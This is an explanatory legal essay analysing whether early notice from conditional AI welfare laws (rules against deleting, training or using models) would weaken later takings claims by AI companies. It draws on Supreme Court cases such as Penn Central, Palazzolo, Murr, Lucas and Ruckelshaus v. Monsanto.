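# Whether early notice of AI welfare rules would weaken later takings claims

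## What a takings claim is and how an AI welfare rule could face one

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This provision is called the Takings Clause, and a *taking* is a government action that requires payment under it, such as seizing land for a highway. For about a century, courts have also recognized *regulatory takings*, in which a rule restricts property so severely that the government must compensate the owner even though nobody has seized anything.

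Companies that own AI systems could one day bring such a claim over rules meant to protect those systems. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on training an AI system and on the chips that run it. Four years later, a legislature concludes that such systems can probably suffer. It forbids owners to delete them, train them in certain ways or use them for certain purposes. The company's investment is now worth much less, and the company asks the government to compensate it for the loss.

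Whether a company wins a takings claim depends partly on what it could reasonably have expected when it spent the money, so a legislature has a reason to announce possible restrictions early. *AI welfare* means the interests an AI system would have if it could suffer or otherwise be harmed for its own sake. A *conditional AI welfare rule* is a law enacted now whose duties toward AI systems begin only after a stated event, the *trigger*, such as an official scientific finding. Such a law would give companies *notice*, meaning that they would know, or should know, that restrictions might come. The law might weaken their later claims, or it might mainly lead them to sue sooner.

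### From seizure to regulation

The Takings Clause lets the government take private property but requires it to pay compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) separates cases in which the government starts the proceeding, and so more or less admits that it owes something, from cases in which the owner sues, arguing that the government has in effect taken property without admitting it. An AI company objecting to a welfare rule would bring the second kind of case. If the rule were federal, the company would usually sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally does not block a law. The clause also applies to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, and since a 2019 decision an owner can bring a claim against a state in federal court without first seeking compensation through the state's procedures.

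In 1871 the Supreme Court read the clause as covering only "direct appropriation" of property, not losses that followed from lawful government action. The Court extended the clause to regulation in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). In 1878 the coal company had sold the surface of a plot of land but kept the coal beneath it and the right to remove all of it. Under the deed, the buyer accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which forbade mining anthracite coal in ways that caused houses and other structures to sink. The Mahons, who held the surface under the 1878 deed, relied on the act to try to stop the company from mining under their home.

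The Court ruled for the company in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes reasoned that a right to coal has value only if the owner can mine it at a profit, so a law that makes mining commercially impracticable has nearly the same effect as taking the coal. He conceded that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay every time a change in the law reduced the value of property. He treated the difference as one of degree, with a regulation becoming a taking when it "goes too far." Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) describes the principle as novel at the time.

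Justice Louis Brandeis dissented with an argument that a defender of an AI welfare rule would want to use. He argued that a use of property can be harmless for years and then threaten the public when conditions change. The legislature may then prohibit that use without compensating the owner, in his view, because it is stopping a harm and isn't taking the property for itself. Good evidence that AI systems can suffer would be roughly this kind of change. But Brandeis was writing about danger to people, and it is far from obvious that a court would treat harm to an AI system the same way.

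Holmes's opinion also contains an early form of the notice argument, which in that case helped the owner of the restricted property. People who had bought only the surface, at a low price according to the company's lawyers, had knowingly taken a risk, and Holmes saw no reason to give them more than they had paid for.

### The Penn Central test

Holmes did not say how to tell when a regulation goes too far. The test that courts now apply to most regulatory takings comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York adopted a landmarks law in 1965, and in August 1967 the city's landmarks commission designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark. The owner, Penn Central, had opposed the designation but did not challenge it in court. In January 1968 it signed a lease with a developer, UGP Properties, which would build an office tower above the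 station and pay $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterward. The commission rejected two designs, one of 55 stories and one of 53. Penn Central and UGP sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three.

Justice William Brennan acknowledged in his majority opinion that the Court had no "set formula" for these cases, and FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* describes the field similarly today. Brennan instead listed factors to weigh: the rule's economic impact on the owner, how far it interferes with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government action.

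On economic impact, Penn Central argued that the city had taken all of its rights to the air above the station. Brennan answered that the Court measures the loss against "the parcel as a whole", here the entire city block. Penn Central accepted that the terminal could earn a reasonable return as it stood, and the company could transfer its unused building rights to at least eight nearby sites. A fall in value was also not enough by itself to establish a taking, and Brennan cited earlier decisions that had upheld rules despite losses of 75 and 87.5 percent.

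An AI company's claim would depend heavily on what the court counts as the whole property. Suppose a law forbids all use of one model worth $1 billion, and the company's models are worth $10 billion together. The loss is 100 percent if the court counts only that model, and 10 percent if it counts them all. Landowners can argue from lot lines, but it is hard to say what the equivalent is for a family of models that share code, data and customers.

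The expectations factor went against Penn Central because the law let it keep running the station as a railroad terminal with offices and shops, as it had for 65 years. Brennan called this its "primary expectation" for the property. The lease came five months after the landmark designation, so the Court could have held that both companies knew about the restrictions when they signed it, but the opinion mentions the dates without relying on them. By the same reasoning, a welfare rule would probably fare well if it let a company keep selling access to its model and banned only some way of training the next one, but not if it shut the service down.

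The character of the action is the vaguest factor. Brennan wrote that courts find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when a public program adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". When Penn Central complained that the city had singled it out, Brennan answered that the law covered more than 400 landmarks and 31 historic districts. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, noted that the city had more than a million buildings and asked why a few owners should bear the cost of preservation that benefited everyone. He also objected that the law went beyond prohibition by requiring owners to preserve their buildings at their own expense, under threat of criminal penalties.

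Both complaints would also apply to AI welfare rules. A ban on deleting a model resembles a preservation order, because someone has to pay to store the model. A statute that in practice bound only a few large developers would look more like the landmarks law Rehnquist described than like ordinary zoning.

### Where "investment-backed expectations" came from

The phrase does not appear in Holmes's opinion, although Brennan cited *Mahon* as the leading case for it. *Investment-Backed Expectations*, a 1987 study by the land-use scholar Mandelker, traces it to a 1967 article by Frank Michelman of Harvard Law School, which Brennan also cited. Michelman was trying to explain why courts care about how much value a rule destroys. He argued that people suffer a particular kind of injury when government wipes out a "distinctly perceived, sharply crystallized" expectation in which they have invested.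 The owner of an existing business that new zoning forbids suffers this injury, but a nearby speculator with vacant land and no specific plans does not, because the speculator still holds the same possibilities as before, though they are now worth somewhat less.

Michelman also connected this point to notice. In his example, someone buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating a ban on building there. The price should already reflect the chance of a ban. If the ban comes, the buyer has lost a gamble and has little more claim to compensation than the holder of a losing sweepstakes ticket. The case for announcing AI welfare rules early comes from this argument.

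In his 1985 book *Takings*, which Mandelker quotes, Richard Epstein objected that the clause "has no force or effect" if notice is enough to cancel the duty to pay. A government could then announce every restriction in advance and never owe anything. Epstein added that the discount protects only the buyer, and that whoever owned the land when the debate began takes the loss. Mandelker thought the second point was mistaken, since the seller can contest the restriction or bargain over it in the sale, but he agreed that Michelman's exception would let regulators define the limits of their own liability.

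In AI, the objection about sellers applies to a developer whose model already exists when a rule is announced, because it invested before the announcement could give it notice. A developer that starts training after the announcement is like the highway buyer, because it can choose to spend less.

The wording of the factor has also changed. Brennan wrote of "distinct" expectations, but the Congressional Research Service (2005) notes that most later decisions use "reasonable" instead. Mandelker explains that a distinct expectation needs some concrete form, such as a reserved mineral right or a business in operation, while a reasonable one has to be appropriate in the circumstances. A company that trains a model after a warning may well have a distinct expectation of profit, with contracts and budgets as evidence. The warning mainly affects whether that expectation is reasonable. A 1984 decision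 that Mandelker discusses also suggests that notice matters, because it describes the burdens the public should bear as "substantial and unforeseeable".

### Takings that skip the balancing

Some government actions are *per se takings*, which courts find without weighing the Penn Central factors. One kind is physical occupation. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a law that made landlords accept cable television equipment filling about one and a half cubic feet on the outside of each building. The Court found a taking in 1982 despite the trivial cost. In 2021 it also found a taking in a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Another kind is a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of property.

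In per se takings cases, courts do not ask what the owner expected, so early notice helps the government much less. A company facing a welfare rule would therefore try to fit its claim into a per se category. It might be able to do so if the rule required it to admit welfare inspectors to a data center or banned it from running a model at all. A per se claim against a total ban is doubtful, because judges disagree about whether the rule on total loss of use applies to anything other than land.

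### What a welfare rule might restrict

An AI welfare rule could affect several kinds of property at once. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. They are usually a developer's most valuable asset and the one most exposed to such a rule.

| What the rule forbids | What the owner loses | Property affected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a model's weights | Freedom to retire a model and stop paying for storage | Weights; storage hardware |
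| Certain training methods | The value of techniques it developed or planned around | Trade secrets; data and labor contracts; chips bought for that training |
| Certain uses of a model | Revenue from those uses | Weights; customer contracts; chips |

A rack of processors is plainly property under the Takings Clause, which covers real and personal property, both tangible and intangible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*. But the owner can usually run other software on the processors, which keeps the loss small. A claim based on contracts is weaker. Holmes counted the destruction of contract rights against the Kohler Act, but Brandeis, quoting an earlier decision, argued that people cannot put their affairs beyond a state's power by making a contract about them.

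The status of the weights is less settled. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not cover them, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Patents suit only some AI inventions and may not count as property under the clause. That leaves trade secrets, which the Supreme Court recognized as property for takings purposes in 1984, though courts have said little since. Musser finds one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was a taking. One applied the rule for a total loss of property, while the other would have kept that rule for land and relied on the Penn Central test.

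Musser is concerned with disclosure, which destroys a trade secret. Most welfare rules would not destroy one. A company barred from deleting its model, or from using it for certain purposes, would still have its secret and could still keep rivals from using it. The closer precedent may be *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), which Mandelker describes. Federal law banned the sale of parts of protected birds, including artifacts people already owned. The Court found no taking because the owners could still keep and exhibit the objects, and it called lost future profits a "slender reed" for a claim. An AI company would answer that it spent billions of dollars on its model to make money from it, not to exhibit it.

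### Two predictions

Supporters of early notice can argue that it reduces the compensation the government might later owe. Once a conditional rule is enacted, a company that starts a new training run is investing under a known risk. It can spend less, charge more, or design a system that the rule would hardly affect. If the rule's condition is met and the company sues, it has to explain why it was reasonable to expect unrestricted use, and the government can start by citing the statute as evidence that the company had notice. On this view, the benefit grows as newer models replace the ones that predate the law.

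The rival prediction is that early notice mostly makes the lawsuits come sooner. A conditional rule could lower the value of AI companies on the day it passes, years before it protects any AI system, which would give them a reason to sue at once. A court may dismiss such a suit for lack of *ripeness*, the requirement that a dispute be concrete enough to decide, but the government still has to defend it. Early notice also might not help against later claims. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), as summarized by the Utah Department of Commerce, the Supreme Court held that an unreasonable restriction does not become acceptable merely because the property has changed hands since the restriction was enacted. A legislature that acted early could therefore pay for two rounds of litigation and still owe nearly as much at the end of the second.

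## Palazzolo v. Rhode Island: buying property after the rule exists

Early notice should help a government most when the owner acquired the property after the rule was in place. The leading decision is *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a dispute over a salt marsh. The Supreme Court rejected the *notice rule*, under which a restriction in force when the owner acquired the property always defeats the takings claim. But most of the justices thought courts should give notice some weight, and later courts have done so, sometimes giving it a lot.

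### The marsh on Winnapaug Pond

In 1959 Anthony Palazzolo, a lifelong resident of Westerly, Rhode Island, formed a company with some associates to buy three undeveloped parcels between a tidal pond and a beach road. He later bought out the associates. The company divided the land into 80 lots and sold six, which left it with about 20 acres. Most of that was marsh, which would need as much as six feet of fill before anyone could build on it. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports* (2002) describe three applications to fill the land in the 1960s. State officials rejected the first because it lacked essential information. They approved the other two but later withdrew approval, citing environmental harm.

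In 1971 Rhode Island created the Coastal Resources Management Council to protect its coast. The council's rules barred owners from filling marshes like this one without a special exception, which required a "compelling public purpose". In 1978 the state revoked the company's charter for failure to pay corporate income taxes, and title passed automatically to Palazzolo as the only shareholder. He became the legal owner seven years after the 1971 law, although he had been investing in the land for 19 years.

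Palazzolo applied in 1983 to fill the whole marsh, and in 1985 to fill 11 of its 18 acres for a private beach club. The council refused both times. He then sued for $3.15 million, an appraiser's estimate of what the land would be worth as a 74-home subdivision. Council officials testified that they would have let him build a house on a dry part of the property, worth about $200,000 as a building site.

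### The notice rule and the reasons for it

The Rhode Island Supreme Court ruled against Palazzolo on several grounds, two of which depended on his having become the owner in 1978. It held that he had no right to challenge rules older than his title. It also held that he could not have had reasonable investment-backed expectations of filling the marsh, because the law already forbade it when he took title. Under this approach, a court never reaches the rest of the Penn Central test.

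Other courts had adopted similar rules. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings suits against the federal government, explained the reasoning in *Creppel v. United States* (1994). The expectations factor protects people who bought property relying on the absence of a rule. Someone who knew about the rule when buying did not rely on its absence and, like the highway buyer in Michelman's example, presumably paid less, so compensation would be a windfall.

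Suppose land is worth $1 million if the owner can build on it and $200,000 if not. A buyer who pays $200,000 after the state bans building and then collects $800,000 from the state gains $800,000, even though the ban cost the buyer nothing. The seller lost $800,000 because of the ban and gets none of the compensation.

This reasoning fits Palazzolo poorly. In 1978 the land passed by operation of law from a company he owned to him personally, so he made no purchase and paid no discounted price.

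### Why the Court rejected the rule

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, first described the state's argument. Because the state creates property rights, it can pass laws that redefine them for the future. On this view, anyone who acquires property after such a law passes acquires only the rights the law has left, and cannot complain of losing the rest.

Kennedy accepted the first premise only in part. A state can limit what owners do, and a new zoning ordinance can lower the value of land without a taking because everyone concerned can see it as reasonable. But other laws, he wrote, are unreasonable and "do not become less so through passage of time or title." Otherwise, a state would no longer have to defend even an extreme restriction once the property had changed hands, which Kennedy described as putting "an expiration date on the Takings Clause."

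Kennedy then turned to the people the notice argument leaves out, those who owned the land when the regulation took effect. An owner generally cannot bring a regulatory takings claim until an agency has made a final decision about the property, which can take years. If the owner dies or sells in the meantime, the notice rule bars the next owner's claim too, so the state may never have to answer it. The notice rule also hurts an owner who wants to sell, because a buyer would get only the rights the regulation allows. In Kennedy's account, the state would keep the difference as a windfall.

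Kennedy also thought the rule capricious. Two neighbors with identical land and losses would have different rights if one was young and the other old, or if one could afford to wait and the other had to sell.

The state reasonably replied that when government seizes land, only the person who owned it on that day gets paid. Kennedy answered that a seizure has a clear date and extent, whereas a claim against a regulation does not mature until the owner has gone through the agency's process. He also relied on *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). The Nollans bought a beachfront home after a state agency had adopted a policy of demanding public access in return for building permits. The Court let them sue anyway, reasoning that the earlier owners had passed on their full property rights.

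The holding was narrower than some of Kennedy's language. The Court held only that Palazzolo's claim was "not barred by the mere fact" that he acquired title after the rule took effect. It sent the case back for a decision under the Penn Central test without explaining how much his notice of the rule should count.

### Nine justices on how much notice counts

Two members of the majority wrote separately to answer that question, and they disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that ignoring the timing of a rule would be "just as much error" as treating it as decisive. In her view, the rules in place when someone acquires property help determine which expectations are reasonable, but what the agency has allowed compared with what the owner wants may also matter. She added that the Court had never held that people who receive property as a gift or inheritance lose their claims because they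 invested nothing.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought that notice should have "no bearing" on whether a restriction is a taking, unless the restriction was part of the state's long-standing property and nuisance law. He granted that a developer might buy land cheaply from an owner who wrongly assumed a restriction was valid, and then get the restriction overturned. He doubted that fairness required the developer to give the profit to the seller, and he saw no case for giving it to the government, which had caused the problem by taking property without paying. He compared this to making someone who bought stolen goods at a bargain give the profit to the thief. O'Connor replied that Scalia had confused whether a government has the power to impose a restriction with whether it owes compensation for it. A government can have full power to impose a restriction and still owe compensation, and expectations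 bear only on the compensation.

Neither concurrence attracted another signature, so O'Connor's view prevailed only because of the dissents.

| Justices | Vote on the notice rule | Weight of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, Rehnquist, Thomas | Reject it | Not decisive alone; otherwise left open |
| O'Connor | Reject it | One factor among several |
| Scalia | Reject it | None, apart from long-standing property and nuisance law |
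| Stevens | Dissent | Relevant, not necessarily decisive, when the taking comes after the purchase |
| Ginsburg, Souter | Dissent: claim not ready for decision | A change of title can weaken a claim |
| Breyer | Dissent: claim not ready for decision | Expectations usually shrink quickly as property changes hands |

Justice John Paul Stevens would have gone further than the table suggests, arguing that if the wetlands rules were a taking, it happened when the state adopted them, and only the owner at that time could be paid. He compared a later buyer to the new owner of an orchard, who can evict a trespasser but cannot collect damages for fruit stolen before the sale. Where the taking came after the purchase, as in *Nollan*, he agreed with O'Connor that notice was relevant.

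Five justices (O'Connor, Stevens, Ginsburg, Souter and Breyer) would therefore let notice count against an owner, and only Scalia clearly refused. In *A Preliminary Assessment of Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, Echeverria (2001), who then directed an environmental policy project at Georgetown, called O'Connor's vote crucial and read the decision as endorsing notice as a relevant factor. He expected long-established rules to remain largely immune from takings claims. He also expected investors who bought restricted land at a deep discount to keep losing in practice, even without a strict legal rule against their claims.

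*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) later strengthened O'Connor's position. Landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that a 32-month halt on development was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, six to three, and held that the *Penn Central* test applies to such disputes. The case was not about notice, but Stevens's majority opinion, which Kennedy joined, quoted O'Connor's *Palazzolo* concurrence with approval, including its warning against rigid rules in either direction.

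### What happened to Palazzolo's claim

Before returning the case to a trial judge, the Rhode Island Supreme Court asked the lawyers for more information. Its order in *Anthony Palazzolo v. State of Rhode Island* raised the questions of what the company originally paid for the land and what it received for the six lots it sold. Both amounts are relevant to what an investor in this land could have expected.

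Palazzolo lost again in July 2005, when the trial judge ruled that he had never had a right to build the subdivision (Gale, 2005, *Anthony Palazzolo v. State of Rhode Island*). The judge gave two reasons unrelated to the 1971 law. The subdivision would have been a public nuisance, because its septic systems would have polluted the pond and its fill would have destroyed marsh that filtered the pond's water. And about half the property lay below the average high-water mark, where under an old doctrine the state holds the land in trust for the public.

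Gale then applied the Penn Central test and found almost no economic loss. The state's experts estimated that preparing the site for 50 homes would have cost about $3.9 million and left the project worth $158,000. A 17-home version would have been worth $8,000. The single house lot that the council would allow was worth between $154,000 and $200,000, about as much as the 50-home project or more.

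Gale measured Palazzolo's expectations from 1959, when he first invested, rather than from the 1978 transfer that had decided the case in the state courts. Even in 1959 the prospects were poor. Palazzolo had put about $47,000 into the property by 1986, and he described the lots left after the early sales as the worst of them. State law had regulated the filling of tidal land since at least 1876, and the forms he used in 1962 had a printed notice that the work was in public tidal waters. Gale also took into account a "well publicized and growing nationwide movement" to preserve ecologically valuable places. In a footnote citing O'Connor, he added that the timing of an owner's title "can and should be considered".

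The decision is weak evidence about how much notice matters by itself, since Palazzolo would have lost even without it. But Gale's list shows how a judge can use the concurrence. He considered the physical condition of the land, the price, older laws and public opinion together to judge what a sensible investor would have believed. A court might do the same with an AI company, looking at its internal documents and the state of scientific debate instead of the printed forms.

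### Later cases give notice more weight

*Guggenheim v. City of Goleta* (2010) is a stronger example of notice defeating a claim. An 11-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the case. Santa Barbara County had limited rents in mobile home parks since 1979, and the Guggenheims bought a park in 1997. When Goleta became a city in 2002, it adopted the county's ordinance, and the Guggenheims sued.

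The Guggenheims lost by eight votes to three. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld wrote for the majority that the price they paid must have reflected rent control, so any unfairness would have fallen on an earlier owner. He said investment-backed expectations must be reasonably probable, not a "starry eyed hope of winning the jackpot" if the law changes. He distinguished *Palazzolo* partly because title there had passed by operation of law and partly because the Guggenheims challenged the ordinance's terms, not how the city had applied it to them. The dissenters thought the majority had brought back the rule the Supreme Court rejected. They had a point, because the majority called its approach a balancing test but relied almost entirely on the expectations factor.

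In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), Kennedy returned to the question he had left open. The Murrs' parents bought two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River in 1960 and 1963 and held them under separate ownership. Rules adopted in 1976 barred the separate sale or development of neighboring undersized lots if the same people owned both. The restriction took effect for these lots when the parents transferred them to their children in 1994 and 1995, putting both under common ownership. The children later wanted to sell one lot and could not.

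The Court ruled against the Murrs, five to three. Kennedy repeated that a valid takings claim does not disappear because someone took title after the law took effect, but added that a *reasonable* restriction that predates the purchase is among the things most owners would consider in forming fair expectations. The Murrs could not reasonably have expected to sell the lots separately, since the rules were older than their ownership. They had also lost little, because an appraisal put the combined property at $698,300, less than 10 percent below the $771,000 value of two separately buildable lots.

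Kennedy's majority opinion in *Murr* adopted the position from O'Connor's concurrence, but only for existing restrictions that are reasonable.

### Circularity and windfalls

The main theoretical objection to counting notice, and the basis of Epstein's complaint, is that it is circular, because the government writes the rules that then limit its own liability. O'Connor acknowledged this danger, writing that if expectations were decisive and existing rules always defined them, the state would have "far too much power" to redefine property when it changed hands. She therefore kept notice as one factor. This limits the circularity but doesn't remove it, because the government still controls a factor that affects the result.

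She kept the factor to prevent a windfall to buyers, but that argument is weaker than it seems. In the earlier example, the land is worth $1 million without a building ban and $200,000 with it. If courts ignored notice, and buyers thought a takings claim had a 25 percent chance of winning $800,000, a buyer should pay up to $200,000 for the land and another $200,000 for the claim, leaving aside legal costs. At that price, the buyer would gain $600,000 if the claim succeeded and lose $200,000 if it failed, for an average gain of zero. The seller would recover part of the loss through the higher price. Buyers get a windfall only when they pay too little for the claim, perhaps because everyone assumed that courts would reject it. The notice rule therefore partly causes the discount that is used to justify it.

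In a 2003 law review comment, *Of Windfalls and Property Rights*, Gibbons argued on related grounds that notice should be irrelevant. If a claim loses value whenever the property is sold, the law penalizes selling, and English and American property law has long disfavored restrictions on the transfer of land. He argued that ignoring notice would let both current and previous owners receive appropriate compensation, but recognized that the justices probably had the votes to treat notice as relevant.

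The windfall argument is strongest when the buyer's discount was large, the seller is long gone, and the rule had seemed settled for decades, as in *Guggenheim*. It would not fit an AI developer well, because a company that trains a new model after a welfare law passes pays full price for chips, electricity and engineers, rather than buying the model at a discount from someone the law has hurt. The better argument against compensating the company is that it chose to go ahead despite the warning.

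That argument is still open to the circularity objection, since a legislature could issue such a warning for no good reason. The best response is Kennedy's condition that the restriction be reasonable. Courts would then have to judge a welfare rule partly on factors that a legislature cannot create by announcing the rule, such as the evidence that AI systems can be harmed and how closely the duties match that evidence. Notice would therefore mainly help a government that already has a fairly good case.

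### When the owner loses all economic use

Even a reasonable warning may not defeat a takings claim if a rule leaves the property with no economic use. David Lucas, the owner in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986. A 1988 law then barred him from building homes on them, and the state trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government must compensate an owner for such a total loss unless long-standing principles of property or nuisance law already forbade the intended use. The Court did not require Lucas to show that his expectations were reasonable.

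In *Palm Beach Isles v. United States* (2000), the owners wanted to fill about 50 acres in Florida, most of it under a lake, and the Army Corps of Engineers refused a permit. The Federal Circuit held that if the refusal removed all economic use, the owners could recover regardless of what they had expected when they invested. The court reasoned that expectations help decide whether a partial loss is severe and unfair enough to require payment, but a total loss already meets that test under *Lucas*.

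*Palazzolo* did not settle whether notice matters in total-loss cases. Kennedy wrote that a law does not become a long-standing background principle merely because the legislature enacts it, or because the land is sold. But Palazzolo could still build a valuable house, so his total-loss claim failed. Echeverria thought there was a strong argument for considering notice even when the loss is total, and a different Federal Circuit panel had taken that position in 1999.

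AI companies face a further obstacle from *Lucas* itself. Scalia's majority opinion distinguished land from personal property. Because states have traditionally had so much control over commerce, he wrote, an owner of personal property ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A government would quote this against a company whose model it had banned. The company could answer that it doesn't sell the model but runs it and charges for access. It is uncertain which argument would win. A legislature that wanted to benefit from early notice would do better to leave companies some profitable use of their models, which would keep the dispute under the *Penn Central* test.

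### Whether the Penn Central test will last

This analysis assumes that the Court keeps its current test, which Justice Clarence Thomas would like it to reconsider. In his *Murr* dissent, he asked the Court to reexamine whether regulatory takings law has a basis in the original public meaning of the Constitution. He repeated the request in 2021, when the Court declined to hear *Bridge Aina Le'a v. Hawaii Land Use Commission*, and complained that nobody knows how to apply the current test. He did not commit to a replacement. If there is no such thing as a regulatory taking, he wrote, the Court should say so, and if there is, it should make clear when one occurs. A ruling that regulatory takings do not exist would protect most AI welfare rules from takings claims whether or not anyone had notice, while a ruling that clarifies when they occur might produce a test that gives notice no weight.

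The Court does not appear to have agreed to reconsider *Penn Central* in 2025 or 2026. On March 2, 2026, it declined to hear a case in which a federal agency had told a California water district to divert less water from a river to protect endangered steelhead trout. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, had urged the justices to use the case to overhaul regulatory takings law (WLF, *United Water Conservation District v. United States*, 2026). On June 8, the Court also declined a case about increasingly strict zoning in the Florida Keys (Bolado, *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*, 2026). The justices rarely explain such refusals, and a refusal does not endorse the existing law. For now, lower courts still have to apply *Penn Central* and consider notice as part of it.

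### From marshland to a rule that has not yet taken effect

*Palazzolo* concerned land, which outlasts its owners, and several of Kennedy's reasons depend on that. He worried about heirs and buyers who take over property before the previous owner has had time to bring a claim. That worry doesn't apply to a model trained after a welfare law passes, because the model has no previous owner, so the government's argument from notice is stronger than it was in Rhode Island. The worry does apply if a company trained its model before the law and then sold it, merged with another firm or moved the model to a subsidiary. The new owner would be in much the same position as Palazzolo in 1978, and the transfer alone should not destroy its claim.

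The other difference favors the companies. When Palazzolo took title, state rules already barred him from filling the marsh unless he got an exception. Under a conditional AI welfare rule, a developer would know only that duties might begin, at an unknown date, if scientists or officials reached a certain conclusion. A company that saw a 10 percent chance of this happening during the model's commercial life might reasonably invest almost as much as it would have without the law. It could then tell a court that it had considered the warning and still expected to use the model freely. The government would reply that the company took a known risk. *Palazzolo* does not settle this dispute, because nobody in that case had to estimate whether the restriction would ever apply.

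*Murr* is a somewhat closer precedent. The 1976 rules let the Murrs' parents sell their two lots separately and restricted the family only once both lots came under common ownership in 1995. Kennedy wrote that when a change in ownership triggers a restriction, courts should also consider that fact in deciding what owners could reasonably expect. A government defending a conditional AI welfare rule could cite that passage to argue that a rule gives notice before it binds anyone. But the Murr family could have avoided the restriction by keeping the lots in separate hands, while an AI company could not control a scientific finding.

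## Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto: one owner, three periods, different results

Most of the justices in *Palazzolo* and *Murr* treated notice as one consideration among several. The Supreme Court had earlier let notice settle part of a dispute by itself in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), its clearest example of notice deciding a takings claim. The case concerned one company, one kind of property and one federal law, and the result depended on when the company had given its data to the government.

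### Data in return for permission to sell

Since 1947, companies have had to register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it across state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the program in 1970. Applicants submit test data on their products. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data. A rival that could rely on Monsanto's tests would save the cost of repeating them, so Monsanto guarded the data closely.

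In 1978 Congress gave the EPA broad authority to use one company's data when judging a rival's application, and to release safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the provisions. The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that the data could be property, as trade secrets under Missouri law. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted it.

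| Data submitted | Legal terms at the time | Could Monsanto expect secrecy? | Possible takings claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise about health and safety data | No | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | Yes | Yes, if a compensation procedure paid too little |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients; public release of most safety data | Only within those terms | No |

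Suppose Monsanto submitted one secret safety study in each of 1971, 1975 and 1979, and the EPA published all three in 1985. Only the 1975 study could support a claim, even if all three had cost the same and publication had damaged each equally. For the 1971 and 1979 studies, Blackmun would not have needed to weigh the other Penn Central factors, because he thought the expectations factor was enough to decide the matter.

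### Before October 1972: no promise

Before 1972, pesticide law had no rule on releasing health and safety data, although in practice officials did not publish it. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, punished federal employees who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. Blackmun held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, because Congress could later authorize disclosure. The public had long worried about pesticides and the government had long regulated them, so there was a substantial possibility that the government would eventually release the data. There was also evidence that officials already used one company's data to assess another's product, a practice that an industry association had described to a Senate subcommittee in 1972.

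Justice O'Connor, who wrote the influential *Palazzolo* concurrence 17 years later, dissented on this point. She thought publishing the pre-1972 data would be a taking because the law had forbidden disclosure, officials had not practiced it and applicants had not expected it. She also found the majority's reasoning inconsistent. If heavy regulation made it unreasonable to expect secrecy in 1971, it should have done so in 1975 too, because the 1972 law had increased regulation. She added that the Trade Secrets Act carried heavier penalties than the 1972 provision that the majority accepted as a guarantee of secrecy.

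The majority's position makes sense only if a promise about particular data can outweigh the general risk of new rules. Even then, O'Connor made the stronger argument about public disclosure, since a criminal prohibition was about as much assurance as a company could have asked for. The holding still stands, and it would help a government if its legislature had enacted nothing about AI welfare before a company invested. But the holding depends on the long history of pesticide regulation, so a legislature could not safely assume that its silence would defeat an AI company's expectations.

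### 1972 to 1978: a promise the government must pay to break

The 1972 amendments let companies mark parts of their data as trade secrets. If the EPA agreed with the label, it could not publish the data or use them for a rival's application without permission. Blackmun called this an "explicit governmental guarantee" and held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on it. Using or publishing the data under the 1978 law would defeat that expectation and destroy the trade secret.

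The EPA replied that federal law had displaced any rights Monsanto had under state law. Blackmun rejected this because Congress could then avoid paying for any property by overriding the state law that created it. Congress could set new terms for future submissions, but it could not disregard the old promise by applying those terms to earlier ones.

In 1975 Congress extended the protections backward to cover data submitted since January 1970. In a footnote, the majority still refused to recognize claims for data submitted between January 1970 and October 1972, because the claims depended on what the company expected when it submitted the data. A later promise could not have influenced its decision to submit. By the same logic, a warning issued in 2030 should not count against an AI company for money it spent in 2027.

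The 1978 law remained valid even though it broke the promise. The Supreme Court lifted the trial judge's order and let the EPA keep using the data. If a rival relied on Monsanto's data, the two companies first had to negotiate or arbitrate payment, and Monsanto could then sue the government for any shortfall. The promise therefore made the change in policy more expensive.

A legislature writing an AI welfare statute could make a similar promise without intending to. Suppose a law enacted in 2027 guarantees that companies following certain welfare practices will face no further restrictions on their existing models until 2037. A company follows the practices and spends $3 billion on a covered model. In 2032, new evidence leads the legislature to ban most uses of it. Because of the guarantee, the company could compare itself to Monsanto in 1975 instead of having to argue that it reasonably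 expected the legislature not to regulate. Any safe harbor, meaning protection for companies that meet set standards, carries some of this risk.

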